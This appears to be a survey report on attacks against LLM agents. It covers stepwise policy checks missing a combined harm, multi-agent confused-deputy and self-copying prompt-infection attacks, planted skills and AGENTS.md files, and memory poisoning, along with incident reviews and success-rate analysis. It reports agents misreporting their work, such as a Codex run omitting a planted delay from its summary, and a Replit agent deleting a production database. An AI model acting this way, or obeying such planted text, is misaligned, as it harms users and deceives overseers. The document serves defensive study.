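Suppose an employee asks the office assistant to collect new quotes from three suppliers and compare them with current prices. Supplier A replies that it can upload its quote once it has access to the project folder. The reply is a normal request with no hidden instruction. The assistant makes a three-step plan, and a security program checks each step against company policy before the assistant carries it out.

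| Step | Policy that applies | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Read all three suppliers' current prices | Purchasing tasks may use price records | Allowed |
| Save a comparison in the project folder | Staff may keep working files there | Allowed |
| Give Supplier A access to the folder | Suppliers may upload quotes there | Allowed |

Supplier A can now read its competitors' prices, which the company would never have allowed. The second step, saving the comparison, and the third, sharing the folder, would each be harmless without the other. The rule prohibits only the combination, and the program processed the steps one at a time.

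A better check could have caught the problem at the third step by looking at what was in the folder, and so checking the combined effect of several steps. The recipe attack on Agent-E is easier to stop because its last step sends an address to an unfamiliar site, which a check on that step alone could block.

### Is reasoning a separate layer?

One view is that attacks enter elsewhere and only their effects appear in the agent's reasoning. JailAgent enters through memory, PlanFlip through a document or tool result, and Work Loop through skills. On this view, if a company could secure all of these, an attacker would have no way to reach the plan. The survey of embodied agents applies a similar rule. It treats planning as the entry point only when an attacker edits the goal or plan directly. Otherwise, it treats changes to planning as the effect of an attack elsewhere. Under that rule, the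 edits to Agent-E's stored plan are an attack on planning, and Supplier A's e-mail is an attack through data.

The opposing view is that some failures are visible only in the plan as a whole. Truong-Le and colleagues have a separate class for attacks on goals, task state and planning, and Chu also describes harmful plans whose individual actions look harmless. For example, a filter on incoming mail would find no command in Supplier A's e-mail, and a check on each step would find no forbidden action to block. Calling the e-mail a data attack correctly describes how it arrived but does little to help the company stop it.

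Baek and colleagues use both views, recording where an attack enters and what it affects. A separate layer is most useful for attacks that would get past both an input filter and a check on individual steps. It adds much less when the malicious text is an obvious command.

Researchers disagree about where prompt injection ends and attacks on reasoning or planning begin. *Navigating the Risks* (2024), an earlier survey, used "goal hijacking" for attacks as simple as telling a model to ignore its previous instructions. Chu's example of planning manipulation is an e-mail with an instruction to forward a conversation to all the user's contacts. Under Truong-Le and colleagues' rules, this would be prompt injection. Baek and colleagues list prompt injection itself among the threats to reasoning and planning.

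The amount of evidence there seems to be depends on what counts as a planning attack. Truong-Le and colleagues count 11 planning attacks from four sources. They leave out reasoning backdoors, which they class with other backdoors, and any attack that redirects an agent with an ordinary injected instruction. A broader definition would include more attacks, but a company could look for most of the added ones in the incoming text or in a single action. Evidence about plans that are harmful only as a whole would still come from a handful of papers.

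## How does a compromise spread from one agent to another?

The office assistant's mail-reading agent opens strangers' e-mails, but only the coding agent can run programs. An attacker who wants to run a program on the company's machines therefore needs the mail-reading agent to pass something harmful to the coding agent.

### What several agents add

Suppose a stranger sends an e-mail claiming that the attached invoice will open only after someone runs a converter program. The mail-reading agent tells the orchestrator that the invoice needs a converter. The orchestrator asks the coding agent to run it, and the coding agent does, because running programs is its job.

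The orchestrator acted on the report because it came from one of the company's own agents. The mail-reading agent had no permission to run the program, but it got an agent with permission to run it. The mail-reading agent's summary presented a stranger's claim as a fact about the invoice, so the coding agent could not tell that an outsider wanted the program run. If the assistant saves the advice about the converter to its shared memory, agents that had no contact with the attacker can act on it months later.

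Information can also leak back along the same path. He et al. point out that a compromised agent may get confidential data from other agents without direct access to the databases.

### Redirected delegation

The coding agent in this example is a confused deputy, a program that uses its own permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) describes attacks that exploit this weakness. Agents send each other results, status reports and error messages, and an orchestrator uses these to decide which agent should act next. The attacker writes a file or web page that looks like an error message, and the agent that reads it reports the error. The orchestrator then tries to work around the error, as it would with a real one, and calls an agent that can run code.

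The tests covered three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, with OpenAI and Google models from 2024. When a user asked the system to look at a malicious web page, it tried to run the attacker's code in 45% to 64% of trials, depending on the orchestrator. Simple averages of the paper's per-model results are somewhat higher, from 49% to 77%. Three prompt-injection templates from earlier research worked at most 1% of the time. A newer or better-adapted injection might have worked more often, so the comparison does not show that ordinary injection is harmless to these systems.

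A single model's safety training offered little protection. GPT-4o never ran the harmful code when the user asked for it directly, but systems built on GPT-4o ran it in 58% to 90% of the web-page trials. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code. The file-reading agent then wrote some as an example, with a warning not to run it, and a third agent ran it. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent put warnings in the code but reported success to the orchestrator, which told it to go ahead.

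The rates varied greatly with how the attack was delivered. MetaGPT ran the code in 45% of trials with the web page but only 3% with a local file. Triedman and colleagues tested no defences, and the models they used are now old. Their results are good evidence that a system can do what its agents individually refuse to do, but a poor guide to how often current systems would do so.

### Do models obey other agents more readily?

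Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, compared three ways of getting a model to install malicious software. They gave the instruction to an agent directly, hid it in a document the agent retrieved, or had one agent retrieve the document and pass the command to a second agent that could run it.

| Route | Models compromised, out of 18 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | 17 | 94.4% |
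| Retrieved document | 15 | 83.3% |
| Request from another agent | 18 | 100% |

A model counted as compromised if any one of up to 18 attempts worked, so these figures are much higher than the chance that a single attempt succeeds. When only the most effective prompt for each route is counted, the attack still succeeded more often through another agent (100% of the time) than through a document (78%).

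Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models trust other agents more than they trust people or documents. But the second agent may have complied because its only job was to carry out instructions, or because it received the bare command without the urgent, manipulative text that surrounded it in the document. Sending the same bare command to the same agent as a user's request would help to show whether it complied because the command came from another agent.

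A follow-up test with three of the models limited the agents to a tool that checks whether another computer is reachable. Direct injection and injection through a retrieved document still worked, because the models passed the tool a malicious command along with the computer's address. The attack through another agent failed on all three models, because the second agent extracted the address and ignored the rest. When the tool was a more flexible file-search program, the attack through another agent worked on all three again. An extra agent can therefore filter out an attack or help it succeed, depending on its job and its tools.

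### Self-copying instructions

An attacker can also write text that tells each agent to repeat the text in its own output. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) tested this in simulated applications where several agents worked in sequence. The copied text can give each agent a different task. For example, a database agent might add customer records to the text, and a coding agent might then send them to the attacker. To hide the attack, the last agent can leave the text out of its answer to the user.

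One study compared self-copying text with an instruction meant to reach only the next agent. When every agent saw the full message history, self-copying text made scams, malicious links and manipulated content about 14% more successful on GPT-4o. But it made data theft less successful in groups of more than three agents, probably because each agent had to reproduce a long text as well as do its part of the theft.

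Copying mattered much more when agents saw only part of the history. The ordinary instruction then rarely got past the second agent, while the self-copying text kept spreading to later agents, although its success rate was about 20% lower than with a full history. A shared transcript helps an attack spread because every agent can see the original text.

The attack succeeded more often on GPT-4o than on GPT-3.5, even though GPT-4o was better at recognising and ignoring it. GPT-3.5 often failed to copy the attack's text correctly or confused it with the user's request. A more capable model may be harder to deceive but may also carry out the attack more reliably once it is deceived.

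Labelling each message with the name of the agent that sent it reduced the attack's success by only 5%. Combining these labels with a special symbol that marked text from other agents stopped every attack. The symbol alone also stopped every attack at first, but 76% of attempts succeeded after Lee and Tiwari rewrote the attack to get around it. They wrote all their attacks by hand and warn that automatically generated ones might get past the labels too.

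Self-copying text can spread without a conversation, through files that agents save and load again. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) reports an attack that moved this way between different production agent frameworks without any user action. Because the attack was stored in files, it could survive the end of a session.

### A simple model of spread

Whether self-copying text takes hold depends on how many other agents each compromised agent goes on to compromise:

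onward infections = contacts × chance of intact forwarding × chance of being obeyed

Suppose a compromised agent sends messages to four others. Half of its messages contain the malicious text intact, and an agent that receives the text obeys it 40% of the time:

4 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8

Each compromised agent compromises an average of 0.8 others. Because this is less than one, the attack tends to die out, but it can still do damage first. The expected number of newly compromised agents is 0.8 in the first round, 0.64 in the second and 0.51 in the third, and the total over all rounds is four, not counting the first agent.

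If a more persuasive text raises the chance of being obeyed from 0.4 to 0.6, each compromised agent infects 1.2 others on average, and the attack tends to grow. A design that keeps the original text out of most summaries would slow the spread. In the original example, cutting the chance of intact forwarding to 0.25 lowers the average to 0.4, and the expected total number of infections beyond the first agent falls to about 0.7.

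Lee and Tiwari's simulated town shows how memory affects the spread. Groups of 10 to 50 agents talked in random pairs, and each agent could recall only three memories at a time, chosen partly by how important a model rated them. When the malicious text included a request for the highest rating, it received that rating and spread to all 50 agents in about 11 turns. Without the request, its rating averaged 1.94 out of 10, and it died out after three turns. Agents that soon stopped recalling the text had few chances to pass it on. The simulation began with one agent already compromised, so it doesn't test how hard it is to compromise the first agent.

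The formula assumes that there are always new agents to infect and that each one is equally likely to obey. In a real system, agents often run on the same model, so a text that works on one will probably work on most of the others. The formula also ignores memories that bring an attack back later, and differences in what agents are allowed to do. This last omission matters most for a small system like the office assistant, where the converter attack could succeed by reaching only the coding agent.

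### False beliefs that spread through discussion

A false claim can spread without any instruction to repeat it. *Flooding Spread of Manipulated Knowledge in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Communities* (Ju, Wang and colleagues, 2024) simulated a chatroom for agents from different developers. The attacker had full access to one agent's model before it joined but could not change any agent's instructions afterwards.

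The attacker first trained the model to support its claims with persuasive evidence, then edited its parameters to replace a fact with a false claim. In a chatroom with other agents, the agent running this model argued for the false claim and invented evidence for it. More of the other agents accepted the claim as the conversation went on. The altered model did about as well as before on a general knowledge test.

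Some agents stored the chat and retrieved it in later conversations, so the false belief kept circulating after the altered agent had left. The attack requires far more access than sending an e-mail, and the experiments used small open models from 2024 or earlier. Agents with access to reliable sources could check a claim, but a filter that looks for hidden commands would find none, as with PoisonedRAG.

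### A pipeline with reviewers

*Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* measured how far attacks travel through a system of ten agents. An orchestrator and a planner divided up the work. An analyst, a coder and two researchers carried it out, a reviewer and a critic examined the results, and two more agents prepared and checked the final answer. The experiments used GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5.

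| Attack | What counted as success | Success rate across models |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in retrieved content | It passed through at least two handovers without being flagged | 61–72% |
| Poisoned plan or fake verdict from a reviewer | The orchestrator accepted it without verification | 79–83% |
| False signal that the task was complete | Compliance with the plan fell below half | 81–86% |
| Impostor in place of a real agent | Later agents accepted and forwarded its output | 76–78% |

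Retrieved instructions, poisoned plans and fake verdicts typically passed through four to six handovers between agents. The pipeline recovered from at most 22% of successful attacks, and from fewer than 10% of those that used retrieved instructions or false completion signals. Agents with titles such as "reviewer" and "critic" therefore gave little protection, at least when nothing verified where their information came from.

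The paper describes retrieved instructions as the most effective attack, although they have the lowest success rate. It also reports 1,080 attack runs, but 20 tasks with three versions of each of four attacks on three models would give 720.

The paper's main conclusion is that a pipeline's structure determines whether an attack succeeds and that the choice of model matters little. Success rates differed more between attacks than between models, but each attack had its own definition of success. All the runs also used the same pipeline, so they cannot show how much a different structure would have helped.

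### Malicious members of a software team

In *Shadows in the Code*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared three differently structured systems in which agents design, write and test software together. ChatDev and MetaGPT pass the work through fixed stages, while AgentVerse recruits agents for each task and has them discuss it in rounds. All three used GPT-4o-mini.

The tests paired 40 ordinary requests with 12 kinds of malicious behaviour, such as secretly recording what a user types. In one set of tests, the user was honest and the malicious instructions were in the agents' profiles. In the other, the agents were honest and the user added the instructions to the request. An attack counted as successful if GPT-4o judged that the finished program could carry out the malicious behaviour. In a separate check, its judgements matched human ones about 86% of the time.

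| System | Attack success, malicious agents | Attack success, malicious user | Most damaging single stage to compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev | 71% | 93% | Testing |
| MetaGPT | 84% | 45% | Coding |
| AgentVerse | 45% | 71% | Coding |

(The figures for malicious agents come from the most effective combination of compromised stages.)

Compromising only the designers did much less damage than compromising the coders, and almost never worked in ChatDev. Honest coders have to turn a malicious design into code, whereas a malicious coder writes the program directly. Testing is also important in ChatDev, probably because a programmer takes part in that stage and there are few later chances to catch a change.

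Attacking every agent was never the most effective option. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because agents struggle to combine the user's task with the secret one, and testers may treat malicious code from an earlier stage as suspicious.

No system was safest against both malicious users and malicious agents. MetaGPT shows the user's request only to its first agent, which may explain why it resisted malicious users best. But its fixed stages give one agent control of a whole part of the work, and it did worst when that agent was malicious. In AgentVerse, by contrast, other agents can object during the discussion.

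Adding a warning against harmful code to the honest user's request reduced the success rate of malicious agents by 45 percentage points in ChatDev and 42 in AgentVerse, but only 7 in MetaGPT. The attackers did not adapt their instructions to the warning, so even the larger reductions might not hold against attackers who do.

### When a group absorbs a bad agent

More agents can also mean more chances to catch a mistake. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) put one faulty agent into each of six systems and measured how much worse the group performed. They either rewrote the agent's profile to make it commit subtle mistakes or inserted mistakes into its messages. The tasks were programming, arithmetic, translation and judging text.

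| Structure | How agents communicate | Average fall in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | Each agent passes its work to the next | 23.7% |
| Fully connected group | All agents exchange messages with one another | 10.5% |
| Hierarchy | A higher-level agent oversees agents that also talk to each other | 5.5% |

The three types of system ranked in the same order with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and with both ways of adding mistakes. However, the comparison included only two systems of each type. One of the chains and one of the fully connected groups did only programming, the task that suffered most from faulty agents, so the comparison may exaggerate the advantage of hierarchies.

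Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchies' resilience to a higher-level agent that sees several answers to the same problem. In one hierarchy, two agents debate and a third acts as judge, so the judge can prefer the honest debater's answer. The office assistant is also a hierarchy, but its orchestrator has only one mail-reading agent and nothing to compare that agent's report with, so it seems to lack this protection. The experiment never made the judge or other final decision-maker faulty, so it provides little evidence about a compromised orchestrator.

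Huang and colleagues recovered up to 96.4% of the lost performance in the two more vulnerable systems by adding a reviewer that corrected messages and telling agents to challenge one another. The ten-agent pipeline's recovery rate was at most 22%, but the two results aren't directly comparable. Huang and colleagues added mistakes to otherwise normal work and left the reviewer honest, whereas some attacks on the pipeline forged the reviewers' verdicts.

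Voting has a similar limit. Suppose three agents independently answer a question and each has a 20% chance of accepting a false claim. The chance that at least two accept it is:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104, or about 10%

A majority vote therefore halves the risk if the agents' errors are independent. If all three run on the same model and read the same poisoned document, they may all be right or all wrong, and the risk stays close to 20%. For the converter program, a second opinion would help most from an agent that checked with the supplier through a known contact, without relying on the e-mail or the mail-reading agent's summary.

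## Which of these attacks have happened outside the laboratory?

Criminals have used malicious packages and skills to attack people who build or use agents, and ordinary companies have tried to plant favourable entries in assistants' memories. Almost all public evidence of corrupted plans, or of one compromised agent taking over another, comes from researchers.

News reports often mix criminal attacks with research. Criminals target people who never agreed to take part. In a live test, researchers put their own component into a real marketplace to see how far it gets. In a demonstration, they attack a product in an environment they control, which shows that the product has a weakness but not that anyone has exploited it. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution*, an article on a paper by the security firm Noma, lists an attack called ForcedLeak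 as a real incident, although Noma's own researchers devised it and reported it to Salesforce. The same list includes an incident in which a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a production database with no attacker involved.

### Malicious skills on ClawHub

In early 2026 criminals uploaded hundreds of malicious skills to ClawHub, a marketplace of skills for the personal assistant OpenClaw. The security firm Koi audited 2,857 skills and found 341 malicious ones, as The Hacker News (2026) reported in February. Of these, 335 used a fake prerequisite to install Atomic Stealer, a program that steals data from Macs. Koi called the campaign ClawHavoc.

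Other firms support Koi's account. According to Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research group, Trend Micro separately confirmed that ClawHub skills were spreading Atomic Stealer, and Bitdefender found malicious content in about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* describes another malicious skill, disguised as the marketplace's management tool. A variant had nearly 100 installs when Snyk reported it.

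Many of the ClawHub attacks tricked people and did not need to trick a model. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026), a notice from Thailand's national cybersecurity team, describes convincing documentation that led victims to download the malware themselves.

Counts of malicious skills are a poor guide to the number of victims. VPNCentral's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills* counts more than three times as many as Koi, but traces all 1,184 to 12 accounts, one of which uploaded 677.

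### The skills.sh campaign

In a later criminal campaign, the attacker aimed the instructions at the agent. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, published in August 2026, describes how the attacker copied the skills of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and published them under a nearly identical name. The copies were clean when they appeared on the public registry skills.sh on 5 July, but on 11 July the attacker added a setup guide that had the agent download and run a program that steals passwords and access keys.

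The agent opened this guide only when it needed to install or start Paperclip. Some of the skills contained no malicious command and referred the agent to another skill that led to the guide. Installing a skill therefore exposed a user to the attack but did not necessarily cause the agent to run the malware.

For the same reason, the campaign's best-known number should be read with care. By early August, skills.sh showed more than 1.7 million installs for the Paperclip family. The registry counts installs, not people, and this total combines several skills. The family had six skills on the trending list in July. If the total covers those six, anyone who installed them all was counted six times. The average would then be about 283,000 installs per skill, which fits the counts of nearly 300,000 that Zenity Labs saw on individual skills. Some installs also came before the skills became malicious.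 Nobody has published a count of victims.

The evidence for the malware itself is strong. Zenity Labs ran the skills in isolation and saw the program collect credentials. Other researchers had already caught two packages that the same attacker published on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, one in under two hours and the other within an hour. The malicious skills went unreported for three weeks. Vercel, which runs skills.sh, and GitHub removed them within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity Labs.

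Zenity also claims to have found dozens of other malicious or dangerous skills. These claims have less outside support, and Zenity (2026) announced them together with its new skill-scanning service. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that the firm also found hundreds of empty packages whose names someone had reserved, perhaps for later attacks.

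A newer criminal campaign, TrojanPony, also copies known skills, and it installs a login-stealing program on Windows computers. ID.nl's *Honderden nepmodules voor Claude Code installeren wachtwoordsteler op Windows* reports that the security firm AIR found the malware in 487 public code repositories on 26 November. Twenty belonged to a legitimate developer whose access token the attackers had stolen. These findings come from AIR alone.

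### Packages, tools and extensions

Some criminals have targeted the software around agents without involving a model. On 17 November 2026 an attacker published two malicious versions of agent-framework, Microsoft's official Python package for building agents. According to Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026), the malicious code ran whenever Python started, even if nobody used the package. It searched for stored passwords and keys and tried to obtain new access tokens from cloud services.

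Three firms, StepSecurity, OX Security and Socket, analysed the malicious versions, so the compromise is well confirmed. The package had about 190,000 downloads a month, but that figure does not show how many people installed the two malicious versions, which PyPI blocked. StepSecurity found no confirmation that a cloud service had issued any tokens. None of the firms explained how the attacker gained the right to publish.

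Also in November, *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reported a fake extension for Claude Code on the marketplace of the code editor Cursor. The extension collected information about the user's computer and tried to open a connection that would give the attacker remote access.

Two cases from 2025 show how similar access can lead to different attacks. In July, an intruder added an instruction to the official Amazon Q extension for the VS Code editor that told the coding agent to wipe the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon said that a syntax error prevented the instruction from running and that no customer's resources were affected. In September, Koi reported that the publisher of postmark-mcp, an unofficial MCP server for sending e-mail, had added code that secretly copied every message to an outside address. Earlier versions were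 clean, which makes this a rug pull. Postmark, the e-mail company whose name the server used, said it had no connection with the server.

### A file planted for a coding agent

Coding agents often follow instructions from a file called AGENTS.md in the folder where they are working. In October 2026 the firm Forever Security found a malicious one in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* reports that the firm's software stopped the customer's agent as it tried to install a malicious package. The incident is unusually direct evidence of planted text steering an agent outside a test.

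Nobody knows how the file got there. Forever Security argues that a website could have put it there, because browsers can save a file to Downloads without the user's approval. The news site BleepingComputer checked that step with a harmless file. The package was part of a documented criminal campaign that had gone unnoticed for about two years, and the npm registry has removed it. Forever Security is the only source for what happened on the customer's computer.

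Forever Security then ran its own demonstrations. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reports that the original file worked more than 90% of the time on OpenAI's Codex. On Claude Code, the researchers had to write a different attack, which stole the user's login token about half the time. They argue that neither company has a flaw to fix, since these agents are supposed to follow the instruction file.

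NVIDIA's security team demonstrated a related attack on Codex, in which a malicious library wrote the instruction file. *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes how Codex then added a five-minute delay to the developer's program and left the change out of its summary for reviewers. OpenAI concluded that the attack adds little risk, because an attacker who controls a library can already run code. But the delay would remain in the developer's program after someone removed the library.

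An ordinary code repository can also carry the instructions. Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* (2026) describes a demonstration in which Mozilla researchers gave Claude Code a repository containing no malicious code. The agent followed the setup instructions, met an error that the researchers had planned, and ran the suggested fix. The fix fetched malicious code from elsewhere and gave the researchers control of the computer.

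### Tests on live marketplaces

In June 2026 AIR tested whether it could get its own skill onto real users' agents. The skill, described as a tool for designing web pages, sent the agent to an outside page for installation instructions. The page was genuine at first. Once enough people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with instructions to run a script, which sent the user's e-mail address to AIR and did nothing else.

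AIR got its skill into a GitHub collection with about 36,000 stars, the site's equivalent of likes, and advertised the skill on Instagram. The firm says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some on corporate accounts. The Hacker News (2026) points out that no one has independently confirmed these figures and that AIR was launching its own skill marketplace at the time.

Outside evidence is better for how the skill got into the collection. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, traced AIR's submission and its review on GitHub, and found the skill still available there in September. This confirms the method, but the GitHub record cannot show how many agents followed the instructions.

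OX Security ran a similar test with MCP servers. It reported that nine of 11 marketplaces accepted its malicious server without a review and that only GitHub's blocked it. The test did not measure whether anyone would install the server.

### What surveys of registries count

In November 2026 OX Security published a survey of 542,207 open-source components, collected between July and October from npm, PyPI, MCP servers and skills. The shares below, reported by Infosecurity Magazine, are percentages of the components that OX flagged, so they do not mean that 22% of all MCP servers contain malicious instructions.

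| Sign of an attack | Flagged MCP servers | Flagged skills |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection or tool poisoning | 22% | 26% |
| Code that runs on installation or import | 16% | 0% |

The survey also found that 44% of flagged skills had instructions for the agent to send data out, so attackers who publish skills use written instructions in practice. A skill usually has no installation step and its scripts run only later, which makes the zero less surprising.

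Among the flagged MCP servers, 82% were malicious in the first version OX observed, so at most 18% could have been rug pulls whose harmless version OX saw first. But 67% ran on the publisher's own machines, where OX could not verify the code and a change could easily go unnoticed. Even when a user runs a fixed version on their own machine, its dependencies can change. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) describes an MCP server at the company Corelight that ran with 15 different sets of dependencies in five weeks, although its settings specified one release. Corelight observed this in its lab, and it involved no attack.

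Other surveys have misleading headlines. Snyk (2026) announced 1,467 malicious payloads in a study of skills, but daily.dev's summary of the study reports 76 confirmed malicious payloads among 3,984 skills and says that 36.82% of the skills had at least one security flaw. That percentage is 1,467 skills, so the headline appears to count every skill with a flaw as malicious, even though a flaw can be an honest mistake.

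Paubox reports that another survey found about 600 malicious skills in March 2026 and more than 3,000 in May. The number of skills scanned rose faster, from 60,000 to nearly 900,000, so the malicious share fell from about 1% to about 0.3%. Users could still have faced more danger in May, because the surveys don't count how many people installed each skill.

### Memory

The best evidence of real attempts to manipulate assistants' memory comes from advertising. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were putting hidden instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking the button opens the visitor's assistant with a request already typed in, which asks it to write a summary and to remember the company as a trusted source. The request arrives as if the user had typed it, so the assistant has little to distinguish it from the user's own text.

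Microsoft found 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 60 days of e-mail traffic. The companies are all real businesses using the prompts commercially, and Microsoft does not describe them as criminals. Free tools generate the links, so a company needs no technical skill to use this method.

The 50 prompts are attempts, and Microsoft did not report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the entry, or whether anyone received worse advice because of it. Microsoft also found that some attacks reported earlier no longer worked on its assistant, Copilot. But the count covers only links in e-mail, so it would miss buttons that people found by browsing.

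The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, misreports the 50 prompts as "over 50 companies".

Two demonstrations in 2025 went further than advertising. In February, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a document could make Google's Gemini save false facts about its user once the user typed an ordinary word such as "yes". In October, researchers at Palo Alto Networks used a malicious web page to plant instructions in the memory of a travel assistant built on Amazon Bedrock, a service for running agents. In later sessions, the assistant secretly sent the user's conversation to the researchers. Both attacks worked on real products but had no real victims.

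In a November 2026 demonstration, the firm Darktrace used the memory feature of Anthropic's platform to control Claude Code and copy a 1 GB file from the test computer, Help Net Security reports. The attack needs a stolen access key, so it does not show that an outsider could plant a false memory by e-mail.

### Which layers have victims?

Only supply-chain attacks have clear victims. Microsoft lost control of its own package, and the TrojanPony attackers took over a developer's repositories. The attack on the Nx packages in August 2025 left more evidence than most, because the malware uploaded stolen data to public repositories in the victims' GitHub accounts. The malware also tried to use coding agents on the victims' machines to find sensitive files.

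| Layer | Use outside research | Evidence of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Software supply chain | Several criminal campaigns, some confirmed by independent firms | Stolen credentials and compromised publishers, but few reliable victim counts |
| Data | The planted AGENTS.md file, reported by one firm | None, because the firm stopped the attack |
| Memory | Promotional prompts from 31 companies | No confirmed change to anyone's decisions |
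| Reasoning | No well-documented case | None outside experiments |

(The AGENTS.md file counts as data because it was a document the agent read, although its goal was to install a malicious package.)

This order differs from the emphasis in the research. Truong-Le and colleagues found more sources on prompt injection than on any other class of attack, while most confirmed crime used malicious software that needed little or no help from a model. Criminals may be choosing the easier method. They are familiar with stealing passwords using ordinary code, and they can test the code before using it, whereas an attack through memory or a plan depends on how a particular agent behaves, possibly weeks later.

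None of the well-confirmed cases needed several cooperating agents. In the closest criminal case, reported by the security firm Straiker, agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents, promoted malicious ClawHub skills to each other, and the skills drained cryptocurrency wallets. The report has not been independently confirmed. If it is correct, agents helped spread the attack, but they belonged to different people and did not divide a task between them.

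Forever Security's tests on Claude Code came closer to a multi-agent system. The planted file was meant to make the agent start a helper agent that would connect to the researchers' server. The attack let the researchers run code in the same session in about a fifth of tests. Nobody has reported criminals doing the same.

### Why missing reports prove little

A company may be unable to tell that an attack on an agent has happened. Noma's researchers point out that a log can record an agent loading a skill and later deleting a file, but not which instruction caused the deletion. Memory makes the problem worse, because if a contract went to Anna's false address, the company might blame a typing mistake and never look for the memory entry that caused it.

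Some attacks are also easier to find than others. Security firms can scan a whole registry of public skills, but they cannot inspect the private memories and plans of companies' agents. Victims may not report what they find. The package in the AGENTS.md case went unnoticed for about two years, even though it was in a public registry.

Suppose that each memory attack has a 1% chance of becoming public, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no reports after n attacks is:

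0.99ⁿ

If each attack had a 1% chance of becoming public, the chance of seeing no reports after 100 attacks would be about 37%, so a lack of reports would be unsurprising. After 1,000 attacks, it would be about 0.004%. The 1% is invented, and a lower rate would allow many more hidden attacks. But security firms profit from finding new kinds of attack and publicise them quickly, so a large wave of successful memory attacks would probably have left some trace by now, though a few careful attacks might not have.

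## What does a reported success rate say about a deployed system?

There are so few confirmed attacks on agents' data, memory and plans that a company estimating its own risk has to rely mostly on experiments. A 60% success rate shows how often an attack worked under the conditions the researchers chose. The attack may work more or less often on the office assistant, depending on how closely its conditions match those in the experiment.

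### The steps between an attempt and a harm

An attack through memory has to be stored, retrieved and obeyed, and a deployed system adds a step at each end. If a stranger e-mails the office assistant a false address for Anna, the e-mail first has to reach the mail-reading agent. At the end, the message with the contract has to get past any filter, permission or person that could stop it. The chance that one attempt succeeds is:

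delivered × stored × retrieved × obeyed × not blocked

Each factor is the chance of that step once all the earlier steps have happened. With invented numbers:

0.5 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.0162, or about 1.6%

An experiment that started with the e-mail already in the inbox and used no defences would measure only the three middle factors. Their product is 0.162, so the published success rate for the same assistant would be 16%.

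Other attacks need different steps. An injected instruction that takes effect immediately does not have to be stored and retrieved. In a multi-agent system, every handover adds a step at which the attack can fail, because an agent's summary may leave out the part the attack needs.

The rates being multiplied have to come from the same system. Multiplying the storage rate from one paper by the obedience rate from another would not give the success rate for any real assistant. Pulipaka and colleagues avoided this problem by following each model through storage, retrieval and action. For false memories meant to change how an assistant answers, the whole chain succeeded 41.0% to 73.9% of the time when the later request was related to the memory, and at most 1% of the time when it was not. These tests started with the assistant already reading the malicious document, so a company would still have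 to estimate how likely such a document is to reach its assistant.

Studies also disagree about what counts as "obeyed". Baek and colleagues distinguish three levels. At the first, malicious content changes the model's response. At the second, it changes the agent's goal, plan, stored state or choice of action. At the third, it causes a verifiable change in the outside world that is harmful, unauthorised or lasting. Anna's contract is lost only at the third level, while the JailAgent attack on reasoning counted as a success at the first two. Some benchmarks record the difference. The web-agent benchmark WASP separates partial progress towards the attacker's goal from completing it, according to *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026).

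### Assumptions that raise the rate

Researchers often fix some of the factors at or near 1 to study another. In AgentPoison, for example, the attacker could write to the memory store, so delivery and storage were certain. This is a reasonable way to study retrieval, but the resulting rate does not apply to an outsider who can only send e-mail.

Torres and colleagues criticise the test conditions of two other memory attacks. Zombie Agents targets agents that browse the web and save what they read. Torres and colleagues say it works only if the agent stores the same malicious text hundreds of times, which a memory system that removes duplicates would prevent. MemoryGraft plants false records of past experience, and its researchers tested it on an agent they had built. Torres and colleagues were introducing a rival attack, so they had a reason to stress these weaknesses.

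| Condition in the experiment | Example | Factor it can raise | What a company might have instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker can write to memory | AgentPoison | Delivered, stored | Outsiders who can only send content |
| Memory is empty or nearly empty | MINJA | Retrieved | Months of correct entries |
| Agent stores hundreds of copies | Zombie Agents | Retrieved | A memory that removes duplicates |
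| Researchers built the target agent | MemoryGraft | Stored, retrieved | A product with its own rules for memory |
| Model is old or small | FuncPoison | Obeyed | A current model |
| Nobody approves the agent's action | MPBench | Not blocked | A person who confirms outgoing mail |
| No defence is running | GhostWriter's main test | Not blocked | Filters and restricted permissions |

The row on approval follows from how Dash and colleagues score MPBench. They judge the agent's response in the later session, so the score would not change if a person then rejected the action.

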